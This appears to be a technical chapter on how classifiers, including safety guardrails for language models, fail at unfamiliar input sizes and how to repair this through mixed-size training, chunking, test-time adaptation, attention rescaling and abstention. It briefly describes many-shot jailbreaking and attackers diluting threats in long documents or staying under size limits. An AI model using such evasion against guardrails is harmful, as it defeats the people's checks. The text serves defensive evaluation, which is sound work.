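If a labelled test shows that a classifier loses accuracy at a new input size, the easiest repair may be to change the inputs back to a size that works. For images, that means resizing them to the training size. All 11 vision transformers that Bruce tested were more accurate at their training size than at the largest size he tried, even with his repair. However, shrinking fails if the object fills only a small part of the picture. A bird 40 pixels wide in a 2,000-pixel photograph is only 4 or 5 pixels wide after the photograph is shrunk to 224. Text has no real equivalent to resizing, because a summary may leave out the passage that matters.

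### Training on mixed sizes

A developer who has inputs of every expected size can train on all of them. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2020 with Resolution Switchable Networks. At each training step, they took a random crop from a photograph, resized the crop to five sizes between 96 and 224 pixels, ran the network on all five and added up the errors.

The network used the same weights at every image size but separate batch normalization layers for each, because the mean and spread of its features depend on the size. In a smaller network, MobileNetV2, sharing those layers across sizes lowered accuracy by 1.7 points at 224 pixels and by 2.3 points at 96. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent for ResNet-50.

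| Test size (pixels) | Trained at this size only | Trained at 224 only | Trained at all five sizes | All five sizes, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| 192 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| 160 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| 128 | 73.5 | 66.8 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| 96 | 70.7 | 54.9 | 70.2 | 72.7 |

Joint training raised accuracy at the four larger sizes but lowered it by half a point at 96 pixels, compared with a network trained for that size alone. Wang and colleagues again attribute the loss to apparent object size. Joint training was still far more accurate at 96 pixels than training at 224 pixels alone.

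Distillation, which uses one prediction as the training target for another, removed the loss. Training pushed the prediction at each size to match the predictions at larger sizes and a weighted average of the predictions at all five sizes. Larger images usually, but not always, give better predictions. When Wang and colleagues trained a separate ResNet18 for each size, the 96-pixel network was right and the 192-pixel network wrong on 5.2% of all test images. *Resolution drift* can also be a problem when many devices with different cameras train one model together, and *Mitigating Resolution-Drift in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a similar form of distillation to locate keypoints in images.

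Processing five sizes takes about 2.8 times as much computation per training step as processing 224-pixel images alone. The finished network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. For a size between two trained sizes, Wang and colleagues interpolated the normalization values, and accuracy stayed high. Interpolation requires a trained size on either side, so it doesn't extend the range of sizes.

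Many newer vision transformers train on images of varying size and shape. *UniViTAR* (2025) describes how one of them, NaViT, packs patches from several images into a single sequence and uses a position encoding that can extend to new resolutions. Qwen2.5-VL uses a similar approach.

Mixed-size training can be limited to the last part of training. *SigLIP 2* (2025), a family of models that match images with text, switches to variable sizes after 90% of training. The software resizes each image to a whole number of patches, up to a limit, and keeps its shape as closely as possible. With 16-pixel patches and a limit of 256, a 1,000 × 500 pixel image could become 352 × 176 pixels, or 242 patches. For versions with a fixed larger size, the developers resized the position embeddings after 95% of training and finished at the target size. Those last steps take more compute per image, but far less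 than a full training run.

Some current models provide useful features over a wide range of sizes. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports that DINOv3-B reached 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet at 256 pixels and 84.1% at 768, where an image has nine times as many patches. An older model, DINOv2-B, scored 83.3% at 518 pixels, the largest size in its training, and 82.8% at 770. However, the researchers used labels to train a separate final classifier for each size, so a single classifier for all sizes might do worse.

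For text, the equivalent is to train on short and long documents together. The main drawback is the extra memory and computation. Kramár and colleagues needed 22 times the resources to include long prompts, even for a small probe. The long documents also have to include every class. If most of them are threats, the classifier can learn to treat length as a sign of a threat, as RoBERTa learned to use length in the experiment with Yelp reviews.

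### Simulating other sizes

Developers who lack labelled inputs of the new size can make some by cropping the inputs they have, padding them with other material, or merging their parts, as when they shrink an image or combine the nodes of a graph. The original label may no longer be correct, depending on the task.

| Label | Cropping | Padding | Coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Contains a threat" | May remove the threat | Keeps the label if the added text is harmless | A summary may omit the threat |
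| "More than half the sentences are positive" | May change the majority | Neutral sentences lower the positive share | A summary may change the balance |
| "Beach", which needs sand and water | May remove the water | A blank border keeps the label | Keeps the label until the detail is gone |
| Number of triangles in a graph | May remove triangles | Unconnected nodes leave the number the same | Merging nodes can destroy triangles |

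Cropping can produce many wrong labels. Suppose a 2,000-word document labeled "threat" has a 200-word threat near the middle, and the software cuts out 500 consecutive words at random. The crop contains the whole threat 20% of the time. In 53% of cases it contains none of the threat but still carries the label.

The developer can avoid this by choosing only crops that contain the threat, but someone has to mark where it is. Cropping only the harmless documents would also keep every label correct, but most short documents would then be harmless, creating the same kind of length cue as in the Yelp reviews.

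When training examples are padded, the harmless ones need the same filler as the threats, at the same lengths and positions. If only the threats are padded with Wikipedia text, the classifier can learn to recognize Wikipedia text. Even with matched padding, it may learn to ignore only the kinds of filler it has seen. The probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts found nearly all the long attacks, but its training prompts were probably built the same way as the test prompts.

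Simulating other input sizes also has limits. Software can shrink a large image realistically, but enlarging an image adds no new detail. For graphs, SizeShiftReg's more drastic reductions didn't help.

### Splitting inputs into chunks

A classifier that works on 500-word texts can process a long document in 500-word chunks. As in LongGuard's chunked detection, a short threat then makes up a larger share of its chunk than of the whole document. Each chunk is also a length the classifier works on.

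The simplest rule flags the document if it flags any chunk. False alarms then accumulate in the same way as with max pooling. If the false positive rate is 0.5% per chunk and errors are independent, the rate for 128 chunks is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹²⁸ ≈ 47%.

The next table shows how the rate grows with the number of chunks and how it changes if the rule requires two flagged chunks instead of one.

| Chunks | False positive rate, one flag enough | False positive rate, two flags required | Rate per chunk that would keep the first rule at 1% |
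|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.07% | 0.13% |
| 32 | 14.8% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 128 | 47.4% | 13.5% | 0.008% |
| 512 | 92.3% | 72.6% | 0.002% |

A stricter threshold can lower the false-alarm rate, but confirming a rate of 0.008%, or about one false alarm in 12,700 chunks, takes a lot of data. A classifier that flagged none of 38,000 harmless chunks could still have a true rate that high. Measuring false alarms on whole documents is easier and doesn't require errors on different chunks to be independent.

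Requiring two flagged chunks reduces false alarms but misses any threat that lies within a single chunk. Requiring only one catches that threat but still misses a message whose parts are harmless on their own. For example, one chunk might name a person, another might give an address, and a third might say what will happen there on Friday. If each part adds 1 point and the classifier flags scores above 2, it would flag the full text, which scores 3, but none of the individual chunks.

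Chunking works better when the evidence repeats. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a prompt with harmful examples before making the actual request. Chen and colleagues' chunking method raised the average recall of six guardrails from 73.6% to 100% on 320 such prompts. The test contained only attacks, so it did not measure false alarms.

A chunk boundary can also split a passage. With 512-word chunks, this happens to 39% of randomly placed 200-word passages. Overlapping each chunk with the next by 200 words guarantees that one chunk contains the whole passage, but the classifier then processes about 64% more text.

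Chunking also increases the amount of text that language models used as guardrails have to process, because each chunk needs its own copy of the instructions. The prompt that She and colleagues used includes a task description and a list of unsafe categories. If the instructions take 256 tokens, chunks of 512 tokens increase the total text by 50%, and chunks of 64 tokens increase it to five times its original length. But chunking reduces computation in the attention layers, because tokens no longer attend to the whole document. Ignoring the instructions, dividing a document into 128 chunks reduces the number of token pairs by a factor of 128.

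*RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) presents a three-step method that uses the structure of a text to combine the scores of its segments. RST stands for rhetorical structure theory, which describes how parts of a text relate to each other, for instance as a claim and its explanation.

1. A parser divides the text into segments and identifies the relations between them.
2. An existing guardrail gives each segment a safety score.
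3. A probabilistic calculation combines the scores level by level, following the structure that the parser found.

A segment that describes how to break a lock may look harmful by itself, but much less so if the next segment explains how to prevent it. The any-chunk rule can't use that connection. Zhang and Wan report that their method consistently improved detection on long texts for a range of guardrails and significantly reduced false positives, without any new training. The method requires running a parser and depends on the parser's accuracy, which is probably lower on source code or lists because they lack the structure of ordinary prose. If two segments are harmful only in combination, their separate scores may not contain enough information to detect the harm.

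Many vision-language models also divide large images into tiles, but they process the tiles together instead of combining separate predictions. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) points out that the number of tiles changes in steps, so a small change in image size can change how the model divides the image. With tiles 448 pixels wide, for example, an image might need one column of tiles if it is 448 pixels wide and two if it is 460. A test on a few convenient sizes could miss errors that occur just past a size where the number of tiles changes.

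### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation changes a classifier while it is in use, without labels. The simplest form recalculates the statistics in batch normalization layers. Such a layer converts each feature x to

(x − mean) / standard deviation,

normally with a mean and standard deviation from training. If larger images raise a feature's average from 1 to 1.5, subtracting 1.5 instead of 1 centres it again.

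The recalculated mean also depends on which inputs are in the batch. Suppose a feature averages 2 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the training data has equal numbers of both. The training mean is 1, and subtracting it puts the average cat at 1 and the average dog at -1. If a batch contains only cats, its mean is 2, and subtracting that puts the average cat at 0, halfway between the classes, so the feature no longer identifies cats. Similarly, a mean calculated from a mixture of small and large images may suit neither size.

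*Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) notes that recalculating normalization statistics requires large batches with balanced classes and is not guaranteed to correct the shift. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) compares batches of 1 to 2,048 inputs and finds that methods relying on these statistics collapsed when batches were too small. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) recalculates the statistics for only some of the features, which made failures on unbalanced classes much less likely.

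When image size changes, recalculating the batch-normalization statistics may not be enough, even with good batches. *Mix & Match* (2019) recalculated them for each test size from a small number of training images. This considerably improved networks trained on mixed sizes but had little or no effect on those trained at a single size. The method takes much less computation than the fine-tuning of Touvron and colleagues, but they also updated the final classifier, and that update accounted for most of their gain.

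A more ambitious form of adaptation updates the classifier's weights. A method called Tent reduces the entropy of its predictions,

E = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability assigned to one class. With two classes, a prediction of 70% and 30% has an entropy of 0.61, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Tent therefore makes the classifier more confident in the answer it already prefers, whether or not that answer is correct.

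*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested when test-time adaptation fails. A ResNet-50 with batch normalization did much worse when batches had fewer than 8 images or mixed several kinds of corruption. Networks with group or layer normalization, which calculate statistics separately for each input, were more stable. But under severe noise, a ResNet-50 with group normalization eventually assigned every image to the same class. This collapse scores well on Tent's objective, because constant, confident predictions have very low entropy.

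Niu and colleagues reduce the risk by ignoring inputs with high entropy and by favoring weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy. If the average entropy falls too low, they restore the original weights. A newer version of the method also penalizes features that favor one class. In one test with unbalanced classes, it was 21.9 points more accurate than the earlier version.

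Their experiments used corruptions such as noise and blur rather than changes in input size. Entropy-based adaptation would handle dilution particularly badly. A mean-pooling probe assigns nearly every long document a 73% probability of being harmless, including documents that contain a threat. Training on those predictions would raise that probability for all of them.

Bruce's attention rescaling avoids these problems, because it uses only the number of tokens. It multiplies every attention score by

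λ = ln N / ln N_train,

where N is the number of tokens in the new image and N_train the number in training. Going from 224 to 896 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives λ ≈ 1.52. Computing this takes almost no time, and at the training size λ is 1, so nothing changes.

The formula can't be ideal for every attention head. In the earlier softmax example, an evidence token with a 6-point lead had a weight of 0.96 among 16 tokens. Keeping that weight among 32,000 tokens requires multiplying the scores by about 2.3, but the formula gives 3.7. Bruce shows that λ preserves the top token's weight exactly if that token starts with half of the attention, and that heads that give it more than half need a smaller multiplier.

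On enlarged crops with sixteen times as many patches, rescaling helped 10 of the 11 models but lowered the accuracy of AugReg2 ViT-B by 0.8 points. For that model, a multiplier of 1.2, chosen with 10,000 labelled images, gave 52.8% accuracy on other images, compared with 46.6% for the formula. Bruce also tried raising the scores of only the few tokens that don't become more numerous in larger images. This raised the accuracy of AugReg2 ViT-B by 19.6 points, but three of the seven models tested lost 1.5 to 2.2 points. Even a correction that needs no labels should therefore be tested on labelled images before use.

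### Giving no verdict outside the tested sizes

If labelled tests cover documents of 50 to 4,000 words, the classifier can withhold its verdict on anything shorter or longer and pass it to a person or a stronger model. Applying this rule takes almost no effort. Chen and colleagues' routing table already selects a setting by length, so "no verdict" could be another setting.

Passing documents longer than the tested sizes to a reviewer helps more when they contain a larger share of the threats. Suppose 5% of documents are too long, and the classifier finds 80% of threats in documents of tested sizes but 20% in longer ones, where a reviewer would find 95%. If threats are equally common at every length, passing on the long documents raises overall recall from 77% to 81%. If attackers hide half of all threats in long documents, it raises recall from 50% to 88%.

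Reviewing can cost much more than the number of documents suggests. If 950 documents average 500 words and the other 50 average 20,000, a reviewer who gets only the long ones receives 5% of the documents but 68% of the text. A stronger model is cheaper than a person, but it also needs to be tested on documents this long. Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long attacks in the Gemini study.

The software also needs a rule for documents that are still waiting for a verdict. Letting them through has the same effect as classifying them as harmless, while blocking them makes every long harmless document a temporary false positive.

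Human review may not help with very short inputs, because the reviewer gets the same 14 words as the classifier. Collecting more text from the same author would add evidence if the label applies to the author rather than the single message.

A size limit doesn't prevent failures on inputs within the tested range. A 3,900-word document can have a tiny evidence share or consist of unfamiliar material, and an attacker who discovers the limit can stay just below it. The tests that set the limit therefore have to include documents with low evidence shares and several kinds of filler.

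### Comparison of the repairs

| Repair | Cause it addresses | Large inputs or labels needed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing images to the training size | Unfamiliar object sizes and positions | None | Very low, but shrinking loses detail |
| Training on mixed sizes | Unfamiliar sizes, positions and feature statistics | Labelled inputs of all sizes | None beyond processing larger inputs |
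| Training on simulated sizes | The same causes, if the simulation is realistic | Labels that stay correct after the change | None beyond processing larger inputs |
| Fine-tuning at the new size | Changed features in the last layers | Labelled inputs at the new size | None beyond processing larger inputs |
| Rolling-window pooling | Dilution of evidence in an average | Large harmless inputs to set the threshold | Very low |
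| Chunking, any flag enough | Low evidence share and unfamiliar length | Large harmless inputs to set the threshold | One run per chunk, plus overlap and repeated instructions |
| Chunking with discourse structure | False alarms from chunks read out of context | No training data; labelled documents for testing | Chunking plus a parser |
| Attention rescaling | Attention spread over more tokens | None, though labels allow a better setting | Very low |
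| New normalization statistics | Changed mean and spread of features | Large, balanced batches without labels | Low |
| Updating weights without labels | Shifts that leave most confident answers correct | A stream of unlabelled inputs | Extra training computation during use |
| No verdict outside tested sizes | None; it limits the harm from untested sizes | Labelled tests to set the limits | A reviewer or stronger model for the remaining inputs |
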